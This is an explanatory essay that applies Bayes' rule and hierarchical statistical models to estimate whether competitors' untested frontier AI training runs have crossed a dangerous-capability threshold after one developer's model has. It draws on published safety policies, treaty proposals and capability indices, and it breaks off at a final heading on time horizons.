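# What one AI model's crossing of a danger threshold tells us about models not yet tested

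## Capability thresholds, tests and the runs nobody has tested

Developers of the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many have also written down in advance a level of ability at which they will take some protective step. But each test covers only one model. When one company finds that its model has reached such a level, its competitors may have models of about the same size and date, finished or still in training, for which nobody has published a result. The first company's finding may change what we should think about those models. How much it should do so depends on how much the models have in common and how good the test was, and statisticians have standard tools for working that out.

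### Runs, developers and tests

A training run is the computation that produces a model. An automated process adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well at its training tasks. Engineers do not write the model's behaviour by hand. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well. The usual measure of a run's size is its compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, roughly individual sums) that the chips carry out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

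Frontier developers are the few companies whose newest models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, covers twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. There are probably fewer than twelve frontier developers.

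A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could endanger the public. In biology, this can be a set of benchmark questions or laboratory tasks, a session in which biosafety experts probe the model for dangerous help, or an uplift study, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Testers try to get the model's best performance, for example by using a version that seldom refuses requests and giving it software tools. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt as a lower bound on the model's ability, because later users may find better methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that one evaluation will rarely settle the matter, and recommends basing the judgement on several together.

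### What counts as crossing a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer, a law or an agreement requires some action. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021.

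OpenAI's Critical threshold is an example from cybersecurity. A model at that level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This definition paraphrases *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 announcement in which OpenAI first placed a model at this level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains these levels, commits the company not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

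A crossing is a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer may have shown that the model has the ability, or may have declared the crossing as a precaution because it "cannot rule out" the ability, as OpenAI put it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Companies set slightly different thresholds, though on biology they are close. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' policies contain small variations on one core threshold, which is whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. But what counts as "significantly" is left a good deal to each company's judgement, and the baselines also differ. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's policy at the time used the online resources of 2023. If two companies had identical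 models, one model could therefore cross its developer's threshold while the other did not. Asking whether a competitor's model has "also crossed" makes sense only if the same threshold applies to both.

### Halts that depend on a finding

A conditional halt is a rule that training stops if a stated capability appears. Several companies already have one for their own models. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it surveyed in December 2025. OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" once a model reached the Critical level, until the company had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard. Meta's was to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

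These rules bind only the company that wrote them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company cited a security incident involving its own agents and early evidence that an upcoming model might be at the Critical cyber level. The pause placed no duty on competitors with similar models. OpenAI paused training again in September. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company presented this as a choice it made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

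An international agreement could reach further, and the published proposals differ in what would trigger a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases the trigger on compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, even if nobody had found a dangerous capability. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The limit is strict by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much compute to train as the limit allows. They chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They also argue that the halt must cover all countries, since a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six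 months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that selects models for scrutiny by their compute. Government AI safety institutes audit those models at intervals during development, and if an institute concludes that a model poses an unacceptable risk, signatory states must ensure that its development pauses. As worded, the pause applies to the model that failed the audit, so a competitor's run of the same size continues until its own audit.

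In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive and president called for industry-wide capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Each developer would show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing the next threshold. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A common measure would make it much easier to compare a tested model with an untested one, but OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes, according to InfoCom, that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

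A compute trigger stops every training run above a set limit, whatever its model can do, but keeping that limit up to date still requires inferences from tested models to untested ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute because an evaluation for known dangers can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. But a fixed limit on compute goes out of date. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so somebody has to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The regulator would then be using one model's result to set a rule for every other run of that size.

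### The runs outside the test

Suppose a capability-triggered halt is in force and one model crosses the threshold. An untested run is a training run, finished or under way, whose model has no published result on the capability in question, though its developer may know more than it has published. Untested runs are comparable if, before any test, we have no reason to rank any of them above another. The authority in charge of the halt has to decide what to do about the comparable runs. It could leave them alone until each has had its own test, or stop them all at once.

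An authority that waits for a training run to finish may learn that the model is dangerous only when it is already very hard to contain. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights are also easy to copy, and it may be impossible to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Stopping every run would be a mistake too if most of the models turned out to be well below the threshold. To decide between waiting and stopping, the authority needs some idea of how likely it is that a comparable run has also crossed the threshold.

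### Bayes' rule, with frozen pipes

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. For example, a householder who is away from home on a very cold morning thinks, based on past winters, that there is a 20% chance her pipes have frozen. This is her prior, the probability before the new evidence. Then her neighbour rings to say that his pipes have frozen.

To use this she needs two more numbers, called likelihoods, which are the probability of the neighbour's news if her own pipes are frozen and its probability if they are not. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, these are 60% and 10%. Over a hundred mornings like this one, her pipes freeze on 20, and the neighbour's also freeze on 12 of those. On the other 80 her pipes are fine, and the neighbour's freeze on 8. The neighbour's pipes therefore freeze on 20 mornings in all, so after the call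 the probability that her own pipes are frozen is 12 out of 20, or 60%. This is called the posterior, the probability after the evidence.

The same sum is shorter in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false)

The news is six times as likely if her pipes are frozen as if they are not, because 60 ÷ 10 = 6. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is 60% again. This factor of 6 is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. If it were 1, the phone call would not change her estimate.

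### Evidence and causes

One model's crossing of a danger threshold can be evidence about another developer's model. If the two were built with similar methods and similar amounts of compute, whatever took the first over the threshold may have taken the second over as well. Similarly, when a neighbour calls to say his pipes have frozen, the call is useful to a homeowner because the same cold may have frozen hers.

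One crossing may well cause others, but that is a different claim from this one, and the two are easy to confuse. A competitor that hears a capability is within reach may put more people and chips on it. It may also train its own model on the outputs of the one that crossed, a practice called distillation. In its risk policy, which METR quotes, xAI describes large-scale distillation of a model's reasoning as a very effective way to reproduce advanced capabilities quickly and with far less compute.

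The evidential claim, which is the one at issue here, concerns what a published result gives outsiders reason to believe about a competitor's model. The causal claim concerns what the competitor does after it hears the news. Keeping the result secret could slow the causal effect, but it would not change the abilities of a model the competitor had already finished. If a run is still under way, the competitor can change the later stages of training in response, but we can still ask what the model could already do on the day of the announcement.

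There are two simple and opposite answers to the question of what one model's crossing tells us about untested models. The first is that it tells us nothing, because each developer has its own data, methods and staff, so only a test of a given model can change our estimate of that model. In Bayesian terms, the crossing has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. A treaty that pauses only the model that failed its audit operates as if this were true. The second answer is that if one model has crossed, all comparable models have. This would be true only if the first model's result were impossible unless the others were over the threshold too. A rule that stopped every comparable run after one crossing would fit this view, though an authority could also adopt such a rule because it feared a missed danger far more than an unnecessary halt.

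## How one result changes the estimate for another developer's model

The same short calculation gives both of these answers under extreme assumptions, and a number between them under more moderate ones. It assumes that each model's ability comes partly from things all frontier developers have in common and partly from what its own developer did differently. A test of one model is evidence about the common part, and therefore about everyone else's models.

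### What goes into the calculation

Suppose we measure a dangerous ability on a numerical scale with the threshold at 0. A model at 2 is over the threshold, and a model at −6 is some way under it. We can then write the true capability of any run, say run i, as

θᵢ = μ + δᵢ

Here θᵢ (theta) is the capability of the model that run i produces. The shared level, μ (mu), is the part of capability that frontier developers have in common at a given date. The developer offset, δᵢ (delta), is how far this developer's model is above or below the shared level. Unusually good training data might give a developer an offset of 3, and a poor technical choice might give one of −3.

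Nobody can observe θ directly. What the first developer has is a test score, y₁, which is the true capability plus some error:

y₁ = θ₁ + error

The error could come from an unlucky choice of questions, for example, or from testers who failed to get the model's best performance.

Before the test we are unsure about the shared level, the offsets and the error, but we have rough expectations about each. The usual way to write down such an expectation is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It has a mean, which is the best guess, and a standard deviation, which is roughly how far off the guess tends to be. About two-thirds of the curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The calculation needs four numbers:

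| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m | Best guess at the shared level before the test | −6 |
| τ (tau) | Standard deviation of that guess | 4 |
| σ (sigma) | Spread between developers, the standard deviation of their offsets | 4 |
| s | Measurement error, the standard deviation of the difference between measured and true capability | 3 |

The values in the last column are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. They do not come from measurements of any real model.

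We also have to assume that the shared level, the offsets and the error are independent. For instance, learning that a developer is ahead of its competitors must not change our view of how accurate its test is. We also have to use the same m, τ and σ for every run, which is reasonable only if the runs are comparable in the sense given earlier. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means we could swap the labels on the runs without changing our probabilities.

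Exchangeability has more to do with how little we know about the differences between runs than with proof that the runs are alike. Course notes from the University of Helsinki quote a standard textbook, *Bayesian Data Analysis*, as saying that the less we know about a problem, the more confidently we can claim exchangeability. An outsider who knows nothing about two competitors' unfinished runs has no grounds for treating them differently. If she learns that one of them is using ten times as much compute, they are no longer exchangeable for her, and she needs a different m for each. Many statisticians still find the assumption hard to accept. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes classically trained colleagues who see the appeal of Bayesian methods but cannot accept this step.

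### From the tested model to the untested one

To estimate the result of a second developer's untested run, we start with the score we expected from the first developer. The offset and the error are as likely to be positive as negative, so our best guess at that score was m. The guess had three independent sources of uncertainty, so we add their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) to get the variance of the score, τ² + σ² + s².

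Then the score arrives. The surprise is y₁ − m, the measured result minus what we expected before the test. Some of it may be there because the shared level is higher than we thought, some because this developer is ahead of the others, and some because the test erred. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule divides the surprise among these explanations in proportion to their variances. The fraction that goes to the shared level is

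w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² + s²)

This update weight is always between 0 and 1. It is large when we were very unsure about the shared level, and small when developers differ a lot or the test is poor.

The untested run's capability is θ₂ = μ + δ₂. We have just raised our estimate of μ by w times the surprise. We have no new information about δ₂, the second developer's own offset, so our best guess at it is still 0. This gives

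new mean = m + w(y₁ − m)

We also need to know how uncertain the new estimate is. Before the test, the variance for the untested run was τ² + σ², because we knew neither the shared level nor this developer's offset. The score has made us somewhat surer of the shared level and no surer of the offset. The result is

new variance = τ² + σ² − τ⁴ ÷ (τ² + σ² + s²)

The last term, w × τ², is the reduction in our uncertainty about the shared level. Because it does not include the score y₁, a test of a given quality reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever the result.

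Readers who know some statistics can get both formulas in one step. If two quantities are jointly normal and we observe one, the weight for updating the other is their covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. The score y₁ and the capability θ₂ have only μ in common, so their covariance is τ².

### A worked example

Under the values in the table, a first developer's model that scores 2 has crossed the threshold by a margin of 2. The surprise is much larger, at 2 − (−6) = 8, because we expected a score of −6.

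The variances are 16 for the shared level, 16 for the offset and 9 for the error, which add up to 41. The update weight is 16 ÷ 41, or 0.39, so we should raise our estimate for the untested run by 0.39 × 8 = 3.1, from −6 to −2.9. Its variance falls from 32 to 25.8, and its standard deviation from 5.7 to 5.1.

The chance that the untested model is over the threshold depends on how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean. Before the test it was 6 ÷ 5.7, or about 1.06 standard deviations above, which gives a 14% chance under a normal distribution. After the test it is 2.9 ÷ 5.1, or about 0.57, which gives 29%. The crossing has doubled the chance that the untested model is also over the threshold, but the model is still more likely than not to be under it.

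| Untested run | Before the test | After a score of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −6 | −2.9 |
| Standard deviation | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Chance of being over the threshold | 14% | 29% |

The rise in the mean accounts for all of this increase. The smaller standard deviation slightly lowers the chance, because the threshold is still above the mean and a narrower curve has less of its area that far out. If the mean had risen but the standard deviation had stayed at 5.7, the chance would have been 31%.

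We use the threshold only at this last stage. The new mean depends on the score and the score we expected, so a fully expected crossing would not change the mean.

### Where the surprise goes

A runner finishes a race eight seconds faster than anyone expected. She may have had a tailwind, she may be a better runner than people thought, or the timekeeper may have stopped the watch too early. Nobody timed another runner in the same race. If there was a tailwind, he had it too, so we should expect him to have run faster than usual. Her talent or a timekeeping mistake would not affect how fast he ran.

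The surprise of 8 in the example divides in the same way:

| Explanation | Variance | Part of the surprise | Does it bear on other developers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shared level is higher than we thought | 16 | 3.1 | Yes |
| This developer is ahead of the shared level | 16 | 3.1 | No |
| The test overstated the model's capability | 9 | 1.8 | No |

Only the 3.1 points for the shared level carry over to the untested model. For the tested model, we also add the 3.1 points for its developer's offset, so our best estimate of its true capability is −6 + 3.1 + 3.1, or about 0.2. That is lower than its score of 2 because we attribute part of the surprise to error. The tested model has a 54% chance of truly being over the threshold, compared with 29% for the untested one.

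These parts are best guesses, and the true division could be quite different. The new estimate of the shared level is −2.9 with a standard deviation of 3.1, which leaves about a one in six chance that the shared level is no higher than the −6 we started with. In that case the first developer's lead and the test's error would account for the entire surprise. We can't determine the division from a single score, because we observe only the total and divide it according to variances we assumed beforehand. Someone who thought developers differ more than σ = 4 implies would attribute more of the surprise to the offset and less to the shared level.

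### When the announcement gives no score

If a developer announces that its model has crossed the threshold but doesn't publish the score, we know only that y₁ is above 0. We can still update our estimate for another developer's model by averaging over every margin the first model might have had, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose the example's numbers hold across 1,000 cases in which the first developer tests its model and the second has an untested model. The untested model is over the threshold in 144 cases, and the first developer announces a crossing in 57 of those. The untested model is under the threshold in the other 856, and the first developer announces a crossing in 117 of those. The untested model is therefore over the threshold in 57 of the 174 cases with an announcement, or 33%.

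This is the same sum as for the frozen pipes, except that the likelihoods now come from the calculation. The tested model has a 40% probability of crossing the threshold if the untested model is over it (57 out of 144) and a 14% probability if it is not (117 out of 856), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. On these numbers, the crossing is weaker evidence than the neighbour's phone call, which had a ratio of 6.

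The chance is higher without the score (33%) than with it (29%) because a score of 2 is a fairly narrow crossing. In this example the average margin among all crossings is 3.4, so somebody who hears only that the model crossed should expect a score somewhat above 2, and should lower the estimate for the competitor a little on learning that the score was 2.

Without the score, outsiders cannot tell whether the tested model crossed the threshold narrowly or widely. From the announcement alone, they would estimate a 33% chance that the untested run crosses it too. With the score, they would estimate 24% if the tested model only just reached the threshold, 52% if it passed by 10, and more if the margin was wider.

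Announcing only whether a model crossed the threshold also exaggerates small differences between scores close to it. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) give the example of a threshold of 25% correct answers on a benchmark. They doubt that anyone would call a model at 24.9% harmless and a model at 25.1% risky. In our example, a score of either −0.1 or 0.1 would put the untested run's chance of crossing between 23% and 24%. If outsiders hear only which side of the threshold the score fell on, their estimate is 11% in one case and 33% in the other.

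If a crossing raises our estimate for the other developers' models, a result below the threshold has to lower it, in this case to 11%. Before the test, we gave a crossing a 17% chance. The average of 33% and 11%, weighted by how likely each announcement was, is the 14% we began with.

### The two extreme answers

Suppose that developers differ far more, so that σ is 40 instead of 4. The update weight falls to 0.01, and a surprise of 8 raises the untested run's mean by less than 0.1. The view that only a test of a given model can change our estimate of it holds exactly if σ is infinite, and very nearly if σ is very large.

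People who hold this view are mistaken when they take it as a reason not to worry about the untested runs. If σ is 40, an untested run could be almost anywhere on the scale, and its chance of being over the threshold is 44% both before and after the announcement. The crossing is uninformative because we know so little about any one developer's model.

The update weight also goes to zero as τ goes to zero. In that case we would already know the shared level almost exactly, so we would attribute any surprising result to the first developer's offset or to error.

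The opposite answer, that all comparable models have crossed, follows only if both σ and s are close to zero. If both are exactly zero, all the developers' models have the same capability and the test measures it exactly. The update weight is then 1, the new variance is 0, and a score of 2 means that every comparable run is at 2.

Meeting only one of these conditions raises the chance only a little. If the test in our example were perfect (s = 0) but developers differed as before, the chance for the untested run would rise from 29% to only 34%, because we still would not know the second developer's offset. If the developers' models were identical (σ = 0) but the test had the same error as before, the chance would be 36%. The tested model would have the same 36% chance because its capability would be the same, and the chance would be no higher because a score so far above what we expected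 would probably be partly due to error. *STAT 530* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, uses a model with the same structure and includes a question for students about what follows if the spread between groups is zero or infinite.

### The statistics behind it

Statisticians call this kind of calculation a hierarchical model because it has levels. An AI model's score depends on that model's capability, which in turn depends on a level of capability common to many models. *Hierarchical models*, O'Reilly's extract from *Bayesian Data Analysis*, gives the example of a heart treatment in several hospitals. Patients' chances of survival differ between hospitals, but it is reasonable to expect them to be related, so an analyst should estimate them together.

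The two extreme answers are called complete pooling, which assumes that all the items are the same, and no pooling, which assumes that they are unrelated, according to a case study for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models. In partial pooling, the analyst estimates how similar the items are.

*Bayes Rules!*, an online textbook, compares these approaches in its chapter *(Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors*. The data are popularity ratings, from 0 to 100, for 350 songs by 44 artists on Spotify. With complete pooling, the prediction for any new song is about 58, whoever recorded it, even though the artists' own averages run from 13 to 81. With no pooling, the prediction for an artist's next song is close to that artist's average, but there is no way to make a prediction for Mohsen Beats, a group that is not among the 44. We likewise have no data on an untested run, and can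 estimate it only by assuming that it comes from the same population as the runs that have been tested. In an example from the University of Helsinki notes, an analyst who has fitted a hierarchical model to results from several farms can use it to predict the results of a new one.

Partial pooling also moves the estimates for measured items towards the common average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it lowered our estimate for the tested model from its score of 2 to 0.2. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) is the classic work on shrinkage. It builds on a 1961 result by James and Stein, who found a method for estimating several averages at once that has a lower expected squared error, overall, than using each observed average. Efron and Morris used it to predict baseball players' batting averages. In a later account for general readers,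 Efron and Morris (1977) explain that with three or more players the method can be expected to do better than the separate averages, whatever the players' true abilities. There is no such guarantee for a single crossing, which gives us only one score, so the estimate for the other developers is only as good as the values we chose for m, τ, σ and s.

Researchers have begun to use hierarchical models in AI evaluation, mostly to get better estimates for models already tested. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, pooled one model's results across two kinds of task. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right. There were more than five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions, so a plain average over all the questions gives reasoning much more weight. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two scores.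 Luettgau and colleagues also mention the developer as a further level an analyst could add, on the grounds that similar models are likely to perform similarly. That would bring their framework close to the calculation here.

Other researchers pool at the level of individual questions. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar test questions because a near-copy of a question adds little new information. They found that standard methods overstate the number of independent questions by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. An evaluator who makes this mistake will underestimate s and so give a crossing too much weight. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of whether evaluators can end a test early without changing its conclusions, uses shrinkage to settle comparisons that are inconclusive on their own. According to *Why Hierarchical Structure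 Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, hierarchical models of this type are well established in the natural and social sciences but largely absent from AI evaluation.

In most of these applications there are enough groups for the analyst to estimate the spread between them from the data. A single crossing gives us only one score from one developer, so we have to estimate σ from other evidence, such as past differences between developers' models on the same benchmarks. People may also dispute the values of m and τ. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) handle such disagreements by using a set of priors and reporting the range of answers. Applied to our example, if people agree on everything except τ, and put it anywhere between 3 and 5, the chance that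 the untested run is over the threshold is between 21% and 35%.

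## What was expected before the crossing

The calculation starts from m, the best guess at the shared level before the test, and τ, the uncertainty of that guess. The result depends heavily on m. The worked example used invented values for both, but a real calculation needs estimates based on public information, which may be little more than the date, a rough idea of the training compute and the developer's earlier models.

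### One crossing, three starting points

Suppose we keep everything else in the example as it was (τ = 4, σ = 4, s = 3 and a score of 2 for the tested model) and change only m:

| Best guess before the test (m) | Surprise | Untested run's chance before | Chance after | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 4 | 36% | 47% | 1.5 |
| −6 | 8 | 14% | 29% | 2.4 |
| −12 | 14 | 1.7% | 10% | 6.4 |

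These numbers are illustrative, like the ones they are based on. If we had expected the model to score exactly 2, as it did, the chance that the untested run is over the threshold would have barely risen, from 64% to 65%. The odds rise most when hardly anyone expected the crossing. But even after the odds multiply by 6.4, the untested run has only a 10% chance of being over the threshold, because we initially expected it to score so far below.

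Two people whose best guesses before the test were −2 and −12 have seen the same evidence and applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet one ends at 47% and the other at 10%. Their best guesses are still about 6 points apart. I expect many arguments about what a crossing implies for competitors to be like this, with each side still defending what it believed before the test.

### What the date tells us

An outsider often knows only who is training a model and roughly when it will be finished. The date still helps predict how capable the model will be, because the best models have improved at a fairly steady rate. A single benchmark can't track that improvement for years, since models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses 41 benchmarks,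 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Epoch expects a model with an ECI of 140 to get 25% and one at 150 to get 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by Bayesian methods, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each of the other models gets a score and a 90% interval. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is at 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7).

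The index uses only benchmark scores. Epoch makes no assumption about how capability depends on date, compute or developer, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four informative scores. A model that nobody has benchmarked therefore has no index value. To estimate one, we have to fit a trend to the earlier models.

Epoch AI did this with data from 1 September 2026. It fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that each had the highest ECI when they came out. The line rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the equivalent line for earlier, non-reasoning models. Epoch also calculated a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model on any given date, which accounts for uncertainty in the line and the scatter of scores around it.

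Anthropic announced its latest flagship model on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For a record-setting model released that week, Epoch's line gives an ECI of about 168, with an interval from about 164.5 to 174. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a competitor's run that finishes at the same time, if we think the competitor could also set a record. The estimate changes by about 1.2 points for each month earlier or later that the run finishes.

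In a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, so this one implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. This is the uncertainty about one model's measured score, which combines the shared level, the developer's offset and the measurement error, so it corresponds to the square root of τ² + σ² + s². The interval for Claude Opus 5 suggests an s of about 1.8, which leaves about 2.3 for the shared level and the offset together, so τ must be smaller than 2.3. An analyst who used 2.9 for τ would count the offset and the error twice, and would give the crossing too much weight.

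### What the developer's record tells us

Epoch's line describes record-setting models, and most models don't set records. In Epoch's table, the three Grok models that xAI released between February and July 2026 were 5.5, 10.7 and 9.2 points below the line on their release dates, or 8.5 on average. For Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, the line alone would have predicted an ECI of 164.4, with an interval starting at about 161. Subtracting xAI's average shortfall would have given 156.0, close to the 156.2 that Grok 4.6 scored.

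The close match is partly luck, since the earlier shortfalls ranged from 5.5 to 10.7. The prediction was also easy because Grok 4.6 came out only five weeks after Grok 4.5. Still, an estimate that ignored xAI's record would have been wrong by 8 points.

When two developers have different records, the tested model and the untested one need different starting estimates, say m₁ and m₂. The formula for the untested run becomes

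new mean = m₂ + w(y₁ − m₁)

We now measure surprise as the difference between the tested model's score and the score we expected from its developer. A crossing by a company that usually leads is less surprising than the same crossing by one that usually trails, so it should raise our estimates for other developers' models by less.

### What the training compute tells us

If we know how much compute a run is using, we may be able to do better than a trend over time. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. In the usual form, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, set out before proposing their own, the law for one family of models is

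log(error) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

A family here means models of different sizes built in the same way, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. The developer trains a few small models, measures their errors, estimates α and β, and extends the fitted line to predict a larger model's error. Each family has its own α and β, so a law fitted to one company's models may not hold for another's. Many of these fits use only three to five models.

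Ruan and his co-authors wanted a law that would work across model families, so they collected standard benchmark scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the scores. A single general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three abilities together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute, and our calculation makes a similar assumption about developers.

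Ruan and colleagues then used these abilities to predict performance on harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they fitted a law for how well a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. They report that this law precisely predicted the performance of GPT-4, a much larger model they had left out of the fit. They did not need GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI had not published, because they could work from its scores on simpler benchmarks. These models are now old, and the same fit may not hold for systems trained largely by reinforcement learning on long tasks.

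Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that this approach has two faults. It treats benchmark scores as if they had no measurement error, and the main ability it finds is largely a stand-in for model size. His own version, the structured capabilities model, uses each model's size and benchmark scores. In it, size affects a set of separate capabilities, which determine the scores with some error. On a large set of results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmark tasks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did. That is encouraging for predicting an unmeasured ability from measured ones. But Kearns left out tasks rather than models, so the result doesn't show how accurate the method would be for a developer's next model.

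The main obstacle to using compute is that the companies that matter most seldom disclose it. Epoch acknowledged in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. An outsider can guess, but the guess adds uncertainty. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 6 points of capability on the scale in our example, and our typical error in guessing a competitor's compute is a factor of three. The guess then introduces a further typical error of 2.9 points in our estimate of the competitor's capability. This error doesn't change the update weight, because it concerns only the untested run, but it widens that run's curve. The crossing would raise the chance that the untested run is over the threshold from 17% to 31%, compared with 14% to 29% if we knew the compute.

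### From general ability to a particular danger

If a developer publishes a model's results on ordinary benchmarks but not on the dangerous ability, we can estimate that ability from the model's actual general score instead of from a trend, provided that general ability predicts it well.

The best direct evidence concerns time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the capabilities of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They took the models for which METR had measured a time horizon, used about 60% of them to relate capability to time horizon, and checked the result on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual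 benchmarks usually accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data.

An R² of 0.85 is good, but a skill that a general index hardly covers could behave quite differently. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. Epoch also rescales its specialised indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can show a sudden jump in cyber ability but not whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over the years.

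Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A high index score also may not mean much in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

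One remedy is to give each model several scores. In 2026, researchers extended the index to four skills, which they described as fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering. The extended index still uses benchmark scores, but it estimates each skill separately, with an uncertainty for each. It predicted benchmark scores left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did.

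However, developers and testers have run most models on only a few benchmarks, so about 94% of the possible scores don't exist. With so little data, repeated fits gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a family probably improves on the last. They tested accuracy by removing individual scores while keeping the same model's other scores, so we don't know how well the method would predict scores for a model that has none.

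When we use an index of general ability to set the prior for a particular danger, we have to account for the index's prediction error in τ or σ. If cyber ability is running ahead of general ability at every company, the error is in the shared level, and we need a larger τ. If one company has concentrated on cyber, we need a larger σ instead. We usually can't tell which from one company's result, and the two changes have opposite effects on the update weight.

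### Time horizons and the break in the cyber trend

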